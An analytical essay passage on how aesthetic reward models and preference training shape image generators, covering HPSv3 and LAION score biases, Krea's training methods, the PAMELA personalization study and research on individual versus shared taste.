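Guo and colleagues also used HPSv3 to score real works of art. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73, even though the prompt named Fauvism, the movement of unnatural colour that the team traces to this painting. For comparison, Nano Banana's pictures from ordinary captions averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of about 3.

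Reward models tend to give real art low scores. About 10,000 artworks from LAPIS, a dataset for research on personal taste in art, scored significantly lower than AI-generated images, and some reward models scored them below even the images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. *The Scream* may therefore have scored low more because it is a painting than because of how Munch painted the face.

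One objection is that the reward models learned mostly from photographs and AI-generated images, so their scores for oil paintings may be meaningless. Guo and colleagues reply that generators imitate historical styles, so these scores approximate how a reward model would score an imitation. They add that low scores discourage a generator from producing a style, whatever their cause. They are right about the effect on training, but the scores don't show that the reward models learned to penalize art for being difficult, since unfamiliarity would produce the same scores.

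Photographs are a better test because HPSv3 was trained on them. The team collected 2,928 photographs that are deliberately blurred, ghostly or otherwise unconventional. They ranked below the output of many AI generators on HPSv3's leaderboard.

### The case for a pleasing default

Developers have reasons to make generators produce attractive pictures. Most users want them, most blur is a mistake, and safety requires some control over output. Guo and colleagues answer these arguments. They accept that a generator should refuse incitement, but say that decay, grief and political criticism are not dangerous in that sense. They think clarity is the only quality they tested that could count as a technical matter, but photographers blur pictures deliberately to suggest motion or feeling. They also compare a generator to image-editing software, which would seem absurd if it refused to apply blur.

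Much of this dispute goes away if a default is meant only to settle what the prompt leaves open. A person who types only "water" has to get some kind of water, and an attractive kind is a sensible guess. The prompts in this experiment asked for ugly pictures, so they did not leave that choice open.

Nano Banana's results suggest that a generator can make pleasing pictures by default and still make ugly ones on request. Its ordinary pictures scored 12.1 and its deliberately ugly ones 2.7, and it followed the request for ugliness more closely than any other generator tested. Because it is a closed system, the results don't show how to achieve this. For other generators, the team proposes letting users adjust the strength of aesthetic training or switch it off.

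Guo and colleagues also fear a loop in which users get used to polished pictures and their later choices train the next reward model to score polish even higher. Their experiment didn't test for this.

### Whose standard it is

A generator's default style still has to come from somebody's taste. The LAION aesthetic score, which Black and colleagues used to train the generator that made their wolf pictures, is a useful example because its history is public. Stability AI also used the score to select training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion, so it influenced what those generators learned before anyone typed a prompt.

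Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran the scoring model on about 330,000 images of art. They treated 6.5 out of 10 as a high score, as other researchers commonly do. Realistic landscapes, city views and portraits did best. The differences between painters in the WikiArt collection are extreme:

| Painter | Works in the collection | Works scoring 6.5 or more |
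|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard were French painters of cityscapes. None of the collection's 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6.

Only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art scored 6.5 or more, and 132 of those were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. No work from the department covering Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached 6. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an imperial gaze, though they note that the score also favours flat, figurative pictures over objects. This bias must explain part of the gap, since only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5.

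The team then traced where the LAION score came from. About 60% of its training images were photographs from an English-language competition website, rated by the site's members. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active supplied 87% of the ratings. The figure of 176,000 ratings usually given for the score matches this collection alone. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining images. Christoph Schuhmann, the German teacher who founded LAION, built the model alone. He chose its design by looking at the results, and said in a video that he had weighted the three collections by his "subjective taste".

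The competition ratings may also help explain a bias against gloomy pictures. Members judged each photograph against the theme of its contest, and contests on themes such as fear drew lower scores. The LAION model uses those votes as ratings of the pictures themselves. It also uses only the average vote, although the researchers who first collected the ratings had found that the photographs people disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. Taylor and colleagues want developers to replace the single scale with measures that describe different tastes.

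### Whether AI should share human taste at all

More varied raters would give a fairer picture of what people like now, but some philosophers and researchers doubt that present taste should be the target. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that the problem of giving AI human values includes aesthetic values, but that full agreement between AI and human aesthetic values would be undesirable. This argument supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's "moderate" position that AI should share some human values but not all.

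She explains her reasons in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*. People often misjudge new art, as they did Van Gogh's, and a system that always gave them what they already liked would never produce art like that. A system that sees differently might also produce things people come to value. Her example is early AI pictures, whose extra fingers and misplaced features some artists pursued because no human would make those mistakes. She still wants agreement where a picture has ethical consequences.

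*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* (Li, 2026) applies a similar argument to reward models. A reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. Li thinks initial rejection has been a necessary condition for work that founds a movement, so training on present preferences suppresses such work. But rejection is not a sufficient condition. Most pictures with low scores are bad, so a generator can't find the next *Olympia* by seeking low scores.

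Guo and colleagues want a generator to follow the user when the crowd disagrees, while Helliwell sees value in one that sometimes departs from the user's wishes as well as the crowd's. An artist may have uses for both at different stages of the work. An unexpected draft can show her something she didn't know she wanted, but once she has decided that the harbour should be cold, she needs the generator to keep it that way.

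## Training a generator on one team's taste: Krea

Flux Krea, the version of FLUX that best followed requests for ugly pictures, came from Krea, a company that sells AI tools for making images and video. Krea had decided against training on average taste. It worked with Black Forest Labs, the company that makes FLUX, and released the generator's weights as FLUX.1 Krea on 31 July 2025 (Krea, 2025).

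Krea wanted to get rid of the "AI look". *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), a blog post that quotes Krea's account at length, describes it as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. Krea blamed the look partly on developers' focus on measurable skills, such as following complicated prompts, and partly on the scoring models that many developers use to pick training pictures. Krea found that the LAION aesthetic score strongly favoured pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and brightness.

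### Why Krea rejected pooled preferences

Krea does not object to using large, varied datasets to teach anatomy, legible text or fit to the prompt. These have right answers, and more data brings a generator closer to them. But Krea thinks it is "almost adversarial to mix different aesthetic tastes together". In its example, one person loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, and a generator trained on their combined choices suits neither, as with the divided audience described earlier.

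Krea therefore trained its generator to meet its own standard. According to ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*, which summarises the company's account, Krea first fine-tuned the generator on fewer than a million images chosen to fit that standard. Some of these images came from Krea 1, its earlier generator, and helped keep the results stable. Krea then trained on judgements from raters who understood the look it wanted.

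This narrows the generator's range. Sameness is usually a fault in a tuned generator, but Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes it here as a deliberate way to get a more distinctive style. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the release announcement, calls the generator "opinionated" for nearly the opposite reason, because it surprises users with diverse and interesting pictures. Both descriptions could be true if the team liked many kinds of picture, but the model card from Black Forest Labs mentions a focus on just one kind, aesthetic photography.

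The announcement says that people rated FLUX.1 Krea above earlier open generators and level with one of Black Forest Labs' closed ones, but it gives no figures. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* includes a small test. The blogger used a language model to write a paragraph describing each of three photographs, then gave the paragraphs to FLUX.1 Krea and OpenAI's generator. For a photograph of a cat on a cabinet, OpenAI's picture matched the description better, but the blogger much preferred Krea's. A test with three photographs and one judge can't settle much, but the method is good because a detailed prompt fixes what is in the picture, and most of the remaining difference comes from the generators' default styles. Vague prompts had failed because the generators chose different subjects.

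### Krea 2: what the generator saw first

Krea has since retired FLUX.1 Krea from its own product. In May, Krea (2026) launched the successor, Krea 2, its first generator built from scratch, with a focus on how a picture looks. Krea 2 is meant to produce many different looks and let the user choose among them, whereas FLUX.1 Krea was meant to have a look of its own.

That choice affected the training long before anyone compared two pictures. Lee, Millon and colleagues write in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that they used quality and aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor images, and never to show the generator more of the high-scoring ones. A standard filter might discard a photograph that was blurred on purpose. They also tried to remove all AI-generated images from this first stage, because even a small proportion biased the generator's output.

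Captions can introduce a bias too. In the AI Engineer talk *Training Krea 2* (2026), Sangwu Lee of Krea described training photographs of framed paintings on white walls. The captioning model described each painting but kept leaving out the frame and the wall, so when asked for a painting, the generator produced one hanging on a white wall. Krea removed such images or used fewer of them.

### Hand-picked images and two kinds of pairs

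The training that shaped Krea 2's taste began with a small set of hand-picked images. Lee and colleagues report that quality matters far more than quantity once such a set is large enough, though they don't say how large that is. They fine-tuned separate copies of the generator on different visual domains, then merged the copies' weights into one. This stage helped correct excessive saturation and poor textures. Merging worked less well later in training, when the improvements in different copies began to conflict.

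Krea next trained the generator on a large number of synthetic preference pairs, made by a method similar to delta learning. Delta learning, a technique from language models, pairs outputs whose relative quality is already known, for instance because a stronger model made one and a weaker model made the other. Most of Krea's pairs included at least one picture from the generator itself. This method corrects common faults without the expense of having people compare pictures, but without their judgments the generator can't learn much about the team's taste.

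Krea then used human choices in a smaller "calibration" stage. It collected all of them in house, from people who knew the generator's strengths, weaknesses and quirks. A rater who has seen the same flaw many times will notice a faint trace of it that a newcomer would miss. Lee said in his talk that the team gets more opinionated at this stage about the kind of generator it wants. The technical report doesn't give the number of raters or pairs, or how often the raters agreed.

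### When both pictures become less likely

Krea used a form of DPO and ran into the weakness noted earlier, that the loss measures only the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected pictures. Lee and colleagues found, with several mixtures of preference data, that the generator widened this gap by making both pictures less likely, with the rejected picture's likelihood falling faster.

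Suppose that, for one prompt, the original generator makes pictures like the preferred one 10% of the time and pictures like the rejected one 10% of the time. The table shows two possible results of training, with β set to 1 and each kind of picture treated as a single picture:

| | Preferred kind | Rejected kind | Everything else | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% | 0.69 |
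| Intended result | 20% | 4% | 76% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Both less likely | 5% | 1% | 94% | 83% | 0.18 |

In the intended result, the preferred kind of picture is 2 times as likely as before training and the rejected kind 0.4 times as likely. In the last row, the figures are 0.5 and 0.1. The first number is five times the second in both cases, so the loss improves by the same amount. But in the last row, the generator makes the preferred kind half as often as before, and 94% of its output is neither kind.

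One likely cause is that a well-trained generator can't get much better at estimating the noise in the preferred picture, but it can get much worse at estimating the noise in the rejected one. If the two pictures are similar, getting worse on one will also make it worse on the other.

Lee and colleagues point out that making both pictures less likely is fine if both are worse than what the generator usually makes. When they aren't, the generator drifts from what it learned in pretraining, and fine-grained flaws appear in its pictures late in the process.

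Krea's remedy is a variant of DPO called STPO. Krea says it modifies the DPO formula and adds a second loss to reduce the drift, but has published neither the formula nor a comparison with ordinary DPO. One simple addition would be a penalty when the preferred picture becomes unlikely. Adding 0.1 × −ln(likelihood of the preferred kind) to the losses in the table gives 0.34 for the intended result and 0.48 for the failure, so training would now favour the intended result. Krea hasn't said whether STPO works this way.

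### Four rewards

The last main stage was reinforcement learning with a method like GRPO, in which Krea combined four rewards:

- The aesthetic reward came from an open-source model that reads images and text, which Krea fine-tuned on the preference data from the previous stage.
- The prompt-following reward broke each prompt into separate requirements and checked the picture against them.
- The text reward measured how well the generator wrote words inside the picture.
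- The structure reward came from a model trained to detect errors such as extra fingers and malformed limbs.

Krea added the structure reward because training only on aesthetics and prompt-following produced pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had obvious errors. General-purpose judging models often missed these errors, so the generator received no penalty for making them.

This arrangement follows the distinction Krea had drawn a year earlier. Three of the rewards concern things that have a right answer, and the fourth concerns taste. For the illustrator's prompt, a checklist could cover whether there is a woman, whether there is a window and whether she is waiting at it, but not whether the picture is "dead". Only the aesthetic reward could detect that, and only if Krea's raters had reacted to the same quality.

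Krea also had to choose its prompts carefully. GRPO scores each picture against its group's average, so the generator learns nothing from a group in which every picture scores 9, or one in which every picture fails. The team therefore removed prompts that produced such groups, or used them less, and devoted more computation to prompts whose pictures varied in quality. Lee and colleagues say they designed the rewards and prompts to prevent reward over-optimisation, but they give no measurements from before and after this stage.

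### The prompt expander's house style

Krea 2 also has a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into the kind of long description the generator was trained on. Krea had another language model shorten detailed captions into casual requests that left out many visual details, and trained the expander to turn the requests back into the captions. Krea then trained the expander with reinforcement learning, scoring the pictures generated from its descriptions and checking that each description stayed faithful to the request.

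During this second stage, an expander can learn to use a single safe style that scores well. Suppose a user asks for a harbour without mentioning the light. The pictures score 8 on average if the expander adds golden evening light and 7.6 if it adds flat grey light. Four golden harbours would then average 8, while two golden and two grey ones would average 7.8. A reward based only on each picture's quality is therefore highest when the expander always chooses golden light.

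Krea's answer was to reward variety as well. A vision network called DINOv3 turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the reward rises as the lists within a group become more different. In the harbour example, count the difference between a golden and a grey picture as 1, and between two pictures of the same colour as 0. The mixed group then has an average difference of 0.67 across its six pairs:

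| Weight on variety | Four golden harbours | Two golden, two grey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.47 |
| 0.1 | 8.00 | 7.87 |

Lee and colleagues tried gradually reducing the weight of the variety reward during training. Once the weight became too small, the expander quickly returned to less varied pictures, so they kept the reward active throughout. The table shows why earlier training didn't prevent this. Golden light still scores higher on quality, so training favours four golden harbours again as soon as the variety reward is too small to make up the difference.

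A variety reward doesn't depend on what the user had in mind. The painter who wants a cold harbour is more likely to see one if the expander tries several kinds of light, but the reward would be just as high for four different harbours that she dislikes.

### Showing a style instead of describing it

Users who can't put a style into words can give Krea 2 one or more example pictures. They set how strongly each picture should influence the result and describe the new subject in the prompt. The system is supposed to carry over the style or mood of the examples but not their subject matter.

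It is often unclear which parts of an example are style and which are content. Suppose the illustrator supplies a charcoal drawing of a crow and asks for a woman at a window. The smudged black line is presumably style, and the crow is content. But the crow also fills most of the frame and has its back to the viewer. The illustrator may want the woman framed and posed the same way, or she may care only about the charcoal. A second charcoal drawing with a different composition would help, since whatever the two examples share is more likely to be what she wants.

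Lee and colleagues say one of the most common failures is that subject matter leaks into the new picture. Training data is also scarce. For ordinary image editing, developers can find related pictures in sources such as video, but good examples of a style applied to a new subject are much harder to collect in large numbers. Krea trained the system with a self-supervised technique, which needs no human labels, and then with preference optimisation. The technical report doesn't explain the technique or say how often subject matter still leaks through.

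This feature probably helps an artist who can't describe what she wants more than any of the training on Krea's own taste does. But she needs to already have a suitable picture, and the picture doesn't show which parts of its style matter to her.

### How good the evidence is

Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 is among the top ten text-to-image models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and second among those from independent labs. On the project's code page, Krea says the model is first among those from independent labs. Leaderboard positions change as new models arrive, so both claims may have been true when Krea wrote them.

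The leaderboard ranks generators by the votes of visitors who choose between two unlabelled pictures, so it measures average taste, which Krea had rejected as a training target. A high position shows that a company can train on its own judgements and still please the public. But visitors also respond to sharp detail and correct hands, so the ranking doesn't show whether the pictures have the look Krea intended or how much the in-house judgements contributed.

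The evidence for variety is weaker. A slide in Lee's talk showed four quite different burning skulls from Krea 2 above four similar orange ones from ChatGPT, an example he says he likes to use. A stronger test would measure variety over hundreds of prompts that Krea hadn't picked.

Krea has not published a direct test of its main idea. Such a test would train two copies of the same base generator, one on in-house choices and the other on the same number of public choices, with everything else unchanged. FLUX.1 Krea's good result on ugly pictures can't substitute for this test because the model started from a rawer base. Comparing the two sizes of Krea 2 poses a similar problem. Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* describes the large version as having "softer post-training" than the medium one and giving rawer, more flexible results. Less training on taste may leave more room for the user's own, but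 the large version is also more than twice the size, which could also explain the difference.

A team's taste is still an average rather than a single artist's taste, but it is taken over fewer people, who probably agree more. If they do, fewer judgements should be enough to learn it. The selection for FLUX.1 Krea was still much larger than one person could easily make. At six seconds per image, an artist would need 167 hours to approve even 100,000 images. But "fewer than a million" is only an upper limit, so a much smaller set might have worked.

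An artist who wants to train Krea 2 on her own pictures would do better to start from a version that wasn't trained on the company's taste. Krea recommends fine-tuning its RAW version, a pretrained model it describes as diverse and highly malleable.

Krea's raters had an advantage over most crowds because they knew what look the company wanted. They could reject an attractive picture that didn't fit that look, much as an artist judges her own drafts. But they were judging for everything the generator would make. They didn't know about the painter's brother, so their ratings couldn't take him into account, though she may share their dislike of gloss and waxy skin and so get better harbours to choose from.

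## Predicting one person's ratings: the PAMELA study

A reward model can learn one person's taste only if it can give the same picture different scores for different people. HPSv3 and PickScore can't do this, because their only inputs are a picture and its prompt. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) added the rater as an input. Their project, PAMELA, includes a dataset of individual ratings and a model that predicts them.

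About 200 people gave the dataset's roughly 70,000 ratings, or about 350 each. At six seconds per image, 350 ratings take 35 minutes. The 5,077 images came from two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, and covered art, design, fashion and cinematic photography. About 15 people rated each image, so the dataset shows where people disagree about the same picture. Pick-a-Pic rarely shows this, because its users mostly judged pictures made for their own prompts.

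Raters saw each picture with its prompt and rated it on a slider with five marked points. They were told to give a single rating based on how beautiful the picture was, how much they liked and preferred it, and how much it drew them in. But a picture of a wrecked boat might draw someone in without seeming beautiful to her, and her rating wouldn't show which quality she had in mind.

### How the predictor works

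To predict how a person will rate a picture, the model goes through these steps:

1. SigLIP 2, an existing network that relates images to text, turns the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers. Training leaves this network unchanged.
2. A second unchanged network does the same for information about the picture and for the rater's demographic details, such as age.
3. The model looks up the rater's own vector, a list of numbers that training has adjusted to help predict that person's ratings.
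4. A small transformer, a type of network that interprets each input in the light of the others, combines all these lists.
5. A final layer turns the result into one number, the predicted rating.

The team trained the model on its own ratings together with parts of two older datasets, PARA for photographs and LAPIS for artworks.

Two raters of the same age and background can still disagree, and the model stores that difference in their vectors. If the illustrator keeps giving low ratings to pictures she would call "dead", her vector can come to reflect that, but only if SigLIP 2's numbers differ between dead pictures and live ones. Otherwise, the model can't learn the distinction, however many pictures she rates.

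A newcomer has no vector yet, so she rates 15 pictures. The program combines SigLIP 2's descriptions of them into a profile, giving more weight to the pictures she rated highly. It then finds the five known raters with the most similar profiles and blends their vectors:

w_j = exp(s_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k / τ)

v_new = Σ_j w_j · v_j

s_j is the similarity between the newcomer's profile and rater j's, v_j is rater j's vector, and w_j is that vector's share of the blend. The team set τ, which controls how strongly the blend favours the closest match, to 0.1. If the five similarities are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75, the shares are 39%, 24%, 14%, 14% and 9%.

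Every number in the newcomer's vector therefore lies between the lowest and highest values among those five people. If the newcomer's taste is more extreme than all of theirs, the vector represents a milder version of it, and a taste that none of the known raters share has no good match. This is a serious limitation for artists with unusual taste.

### A small lead over the crowd's score

The team turned each person's ratings into pairs and checked whether the model gave a higher score to the picture that person had rated higher. For people it had not seen in training, the model was right 66.3% of the time. HPSv3, which gives a picture the same score for everyone, was right 64.3% of the time.

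Both figures are averages of accuracies calculated separately for each person. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, explain why this matters. Suppose a generous rater scores every picture between 70 and 90, and a harsh one scores every picture between 10 and 30. If a program always predicts 80 for the generous rater and 20 for the harsh one, its predictions will correlate strongly with their pooled ratings but won't show which of two pictures either person prefers.

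Even so, a two-point lead is weak evidence that the model has learned individual taste. PAMELA's model was trained on slider ratings of pictures from the same two generators, while HPSv3 was trained on other people's choices between other pictures. PAMELA's model may just be better at predicting what this group of raters likes on average.

The lead also depends on how many ratings each newcomer gives. With 5 ratings, accuracy was about 64%, slightly below HPSv3's. It peaked at 15 ratings and fell to about 65% with 20 or 25. The team compared these settings on the same test set that produced the headline figure, so that figure is probably a little too high.

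Another experiment gives more reason to doubt the newcomers' vectors, each of which was blended from five other people's. The team trained a version of the model without personal vectors and tested both versions on all its datasets. Removing the vectors lowered average accuracy for known raters from 73.1% to 71.2%, so their vectors had been useful. For newcomers, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 71.9%, so the blended vectors had made predictions worse on average.

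### Pairs on which people disagree

A better test of individual taste uses only pairs on which people disagree. Suppose Ana prefers picture A and Ben prefers picture B. A model that gives each picture the same score for everyone will be right about one person and wrong about the other, so its accuracy is 50% however well it judges general quality. To do better, a model has to score the pictures differently for Ana and Ben.

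On pairs like these, PAMELA's model was right 61.4% of the time for known raters (about 71,700 judgements) and 55.2% of the time for newcomers (about 13,000).

Maerten and colleagues treat 50% as the score for guessing, but if the test includes any uneven splits, a model could score higher by always predicting the majority's preference. For example, if nine people prefer A and five prefer B, a model that ranks A higher for everyone is right 64% of the time.

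Taken at face value, the result for known raters is clear evidence that the model learned something about individuals. The result for newcomers is much weaker. If the illustrator rated 15 pictures, the model would correctly predict about 55 of every 100 choices on which she and someone else differ, compared with 50 for random guessing.

No model can predict a person's ratings perfectly, because people don't repeat their own ratings exactly. *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of just under 0.6 between people's first and second ratings of the same items. Different people agreed far less, with agreement of only 0.19 to 0.24 on a measure where 1 means that everyone gives an item the same rating. Stable individual taste could account for much of that disagreement.

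People also find it hard to predict each other's ratings. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports a study of 30 people. Participants studied 255 ratings by another person, along with notes from an interview about that person's taste, then predicted 45 more. They did worse than every AI system tested, and their mistakes leaned towards their own taste.

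### Dropping the near-ties

The ordinary accuracy figures count every difference in slider ratings as a preference, however small. If someone rates one picture 62 and another 61, a model that scores the second higher is counted as wrong, even though the one-point difference may only reflect where the person happened to stop the slider.

Suppose the slider runs from 0 to 100, and each rating varies randomly around the person's real liking with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Her ratings will put two pictures in the right order 53% of the time if her real liking for them differs by 1 point, and 96% of the time if it differs by 25 points. Even a model that predicted her real liking exactly would be wrong about which picture she rated higher in nearly half of the closest pairs.

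Maerten and colleagues therefore removed pairs whose ratings differed by less than a set margin, and raised that margin up to the distance between two marked points on the slider. Accuracy rose to nearly 80%, and HPSv3 also improved, by slightly less.

This supports the team's view that many of the model's errors were on pairs without a clear preference. It doesn't mean the model predicts individual taste with 80% accuracy, because the test again used all kinds of pairs. Many pairs with a large gap probably contained a good picture and a bad one, and most people would agree about those.

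The pairs it removed may also be the ones an artist cares about most. The painter choosing one of forty pictures of cold harbours could rate most of them within a few points of each other and still have a firm preference that a slider is too coarse to record.

### How much a person's own ratings add

Two later studies compare predictions with and without a person's own ratings while changing little else. *Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) describes each picture by 390 numbers taken from existing vision models and represents a person's taste as a set of weights on those numbers. Its crowd model uses the average weights of many other raters. A new person's ratings move the weights away from that average, mostly in directions in which earlier raters also differed.

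A single weight shows how this works. Suppose the crowd's average weight on gloominess is 0.2, and people's weights vary around it with a variance of 0.04. Ten ratings from a new person suggest a weight of 0.6, but with so few ratings the estimate has a variance of 0.16. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives:

(0.2/0.04 + 0.6/0.16) / (1/0.04 + 1/0.16) = 0.28

With 100 ratings, the variance of her own estimate falls to 0.016, and the result rises to 0.49. So the model's predictions stay close to the crowd's ratings until the person has given enough ratings to shift them.

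Jadhav and colleagues measured how well the predicted order of pictures matched each person's own order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

| Ratings from the person | Photographs | Photographs, for the raters who agree least with the crowd | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | 0.457 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| 100 | 0.676 | 0.524 | 0.627 |

For typical raters of photographs, the crowd model accounts for almost all of the predictive accuracy, and ten personal ratings add very little. For artworks, ten ratings add a lot and a hundred add about twice as much again. This is encouraging for artists, because the crowd's taste is least helpful for predicting ratings of art. But the method depends on having many earlier raters of similar pictures, and it works worst for people unlike any of those raters.

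*Personalize at Test Time* also gives each person a set of weights, in this case on 50 visual dimensions, and fits them to the person's past choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. It predicted about 77% of Pick-a-Pic users' held-out choices, which was 5.5 to 7.9 points better than the same system with one set of weights for everyone, depending on how many choices each user had supplied. The 77% is not comparable with PAMELA's 66.3% because it comes from different data. The gain over shared weights is more informative, and it is much larger than PAMELA's lead over HPSv3.

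### Steering a generator without changing it

Maerten's team used PAMELA's predictions to optimise prompts. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2 made a picture from each, and the predictor estimated how one person would rate each picture. The best prompt became the starting point for the next round. The process ran for up to five rounds, producing up to 100 pictures per request.

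Here the language model searches for the prompt wording, so the artist only has to rate pictures. But the process can change the pictures only in ways that a prompt can. If no phrase makes them less "dead", a good predictor can at best pick out the liveliest of those it is given.

The process gave fairly consistent results when the team ran it twice for the same person. All the runs started from a prompt about plants against raw concrete. Both runs for one person led to a mystical forest, and both runs for another led to a low-angle view of a city street in vivid colours.

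The team also steered pictures towards the predicted taste of different age groups. The pictures for younger people came out more saturated, but the team didn't check this prediction with viewers of different ages. An artist may reasonably object to a system that uses her age to guess what she likes.

### What viewers preferred

The viewer study tested whether the steering worked. Six people whose ratings were in the training data compared pictures made from 18 prompts. The pictures came from the original prompts or from versions optimised for the viewer, for one of the other five people, or with HPSv3 or Q-Align, another model of average taste. Viewers didn't know which was which.

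The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 7,650 comparisons and reported the scores on the Elo scale, which chess uses for player ratings. On the standard version of that scale, a lead of d points gives this probability of being chosen:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the same Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with 174 Elo points equal to 1 point of reward. The last column of the table uses it to convert the scores into choice rates:

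| How the prompt was optimised | Score | Expected choice rate against the unoptimised picture |
|---|---|---|
| With PAMELA, for the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| With PAMELA, for someone else | 1038 | 53% |
| Not optimised | 1016 | 50% |
| With HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| With Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare, because the same predictor, language model and generator made both kinds of picture. A lead of 27 points means that viewers would choose the picture optimised for them about 54% of the time, so individual taste made a small difference. Of the 49 points that optimising for the viewer added, 22 came from changes that also made pictures better for other people.

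The low scores for HPSv3 and Q-Align show that reward over-optimisation can happen even when the generator's weights stay fixed. Searching for the highest-scoring prompt was enough to find pictures that the reward model overrated. Maerten and colleagues describe these pictures as oversaturated, with a generic "AI look".

Six people are too few to show how well this would work in general. The thousands of comparisons make the estimates for those six more precise, but a different six might have given a different result. The study also didn't include newcomers, for whom the predictor is much less accurate. *Personalize at Test Time* reports a higher win rate, 63.0%, for its own personalised pictures over unpersonalised ones. However, GPT-5.5 judged those pictures using a profile of each user's past choices, and the users themselves might have chosen differently.

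Fine-tuning a generator on PAMELA's scores might produce a larger effect, since it can change image qualities that prompts can't. It would also give the generator more room to exploit the predictor's mistakes. The viewer study can't show which effect would be stronger.

### Liking a picture and wanting it

PAMELA's raters judged how much they liked finished pictures. They weren't trying to make anything, so their ratings couldn't show whether a picture matched what its maker wanted.

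In one of the team's own examples, the prompt about plants and concrete asked for a contrast between cold grey stone and vibrant life. The team published six optimised versions, two for each of three people, and five added a warm light or glow. The language model had instructions to keep the original content but was free to change the lighting and mood, and here the mood was part of the request. Since warm light appeared for all three people, it may also reflect the language model's habits or a widely shared preference.

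Another prompt asked for mossy rocks floating in a sea of clouds, inspired by surrealist art. PAMELA steered the picture towards realistic textures and lighting, which the team presents as an advantage over the stylised pictures that other reward models favoured. Many viewers may well prefer the realistic version, but someone who asked for surrealism might have wanted the rocks to look impossible.

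## How stable taste and creative intent are

People don't repeat their own ratings exactly, which limits what even a perfect learner could infer from them. Learning an artist's taste is harder still if she decides what she wants only partway through the work.

### How much of liking is shared

People's tastes partly overlap. In a 2010 experiment, the psychologists Edward Vessel and Nava Rubin had people choose between pairs of pictures, then correlated the preferences of every pair of participants. Agreement was 46% for real-world scenes and 20% for abstract images, according to Chamberlain's *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (2022).

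*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to five kinds of image, each judged by a different group of people. Chamberlain reports agreement of 66% for faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for artworks. People rated how pleasing the pictures were. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), they also pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen, which measured wanting rather than liking. On both tasks, agreement was highest for faces, followed by landscapes.

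Each group saw only one kind of image, so the people who judged the artworks might have been a more varied group. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors, and they agreed significantly more about the landscapes. Each person's judgements were equally reliable for both, so carelessness can't explain the greater disagreement about buildings.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, separated individual taste from chance by collecting every rating twice. They showed 95 women, mostly psychology students, 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, and repeated the session a week later. If a woman rates one painting unusually high once, that may be chance, but if she does it twice, it is probably taste. For the half of the women who rated by their own taste, the variation in ratings came from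 these sources:

| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that people in general liked more or less (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Pictures that one woman in particular liked more or less (individual taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Women who rated everything high or low | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Changes between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Unexplained | 22.6% | 18.2% |

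Individual taste therefore makes up about three quarters of taste in abstract paintings (46.5 / (46.5 + 15.9)) and just over a third of taste in faces.

The other half of the women were told to ignore their own taste and rate as people in general would. The individual share for abstract paintings fell only from 0.74 to 0.68. These women apparently had different ideas of what the public likes, so telling annotators to judge for the public may not remove individual taste from their ratings.

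### Rating the same picture twice

People change their ratings within minutes. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023), 50 people rated the beauty of 75 varied photographs on a slider from 1 to 7, then rated them all again in the same session. The differences between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91 points.

People might have seemed consistent only because they remembered their first answers. To test this, the team gave every photograph a name, such as Brooke or Fred, and asked people to rate the photographs again from the names alone. These recollections predicted only 2% of the variation in ratings. Correcting for memory raised the standard deviation slightly, to 1.00.

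That figure gives an estimate of how often a person would reverse her own ranking of two pictures, if both ratings are equally noisy and the noise follows a bell curve:

| Real difference in liking | Ratings put the pictures in the right order | Two sessions give opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
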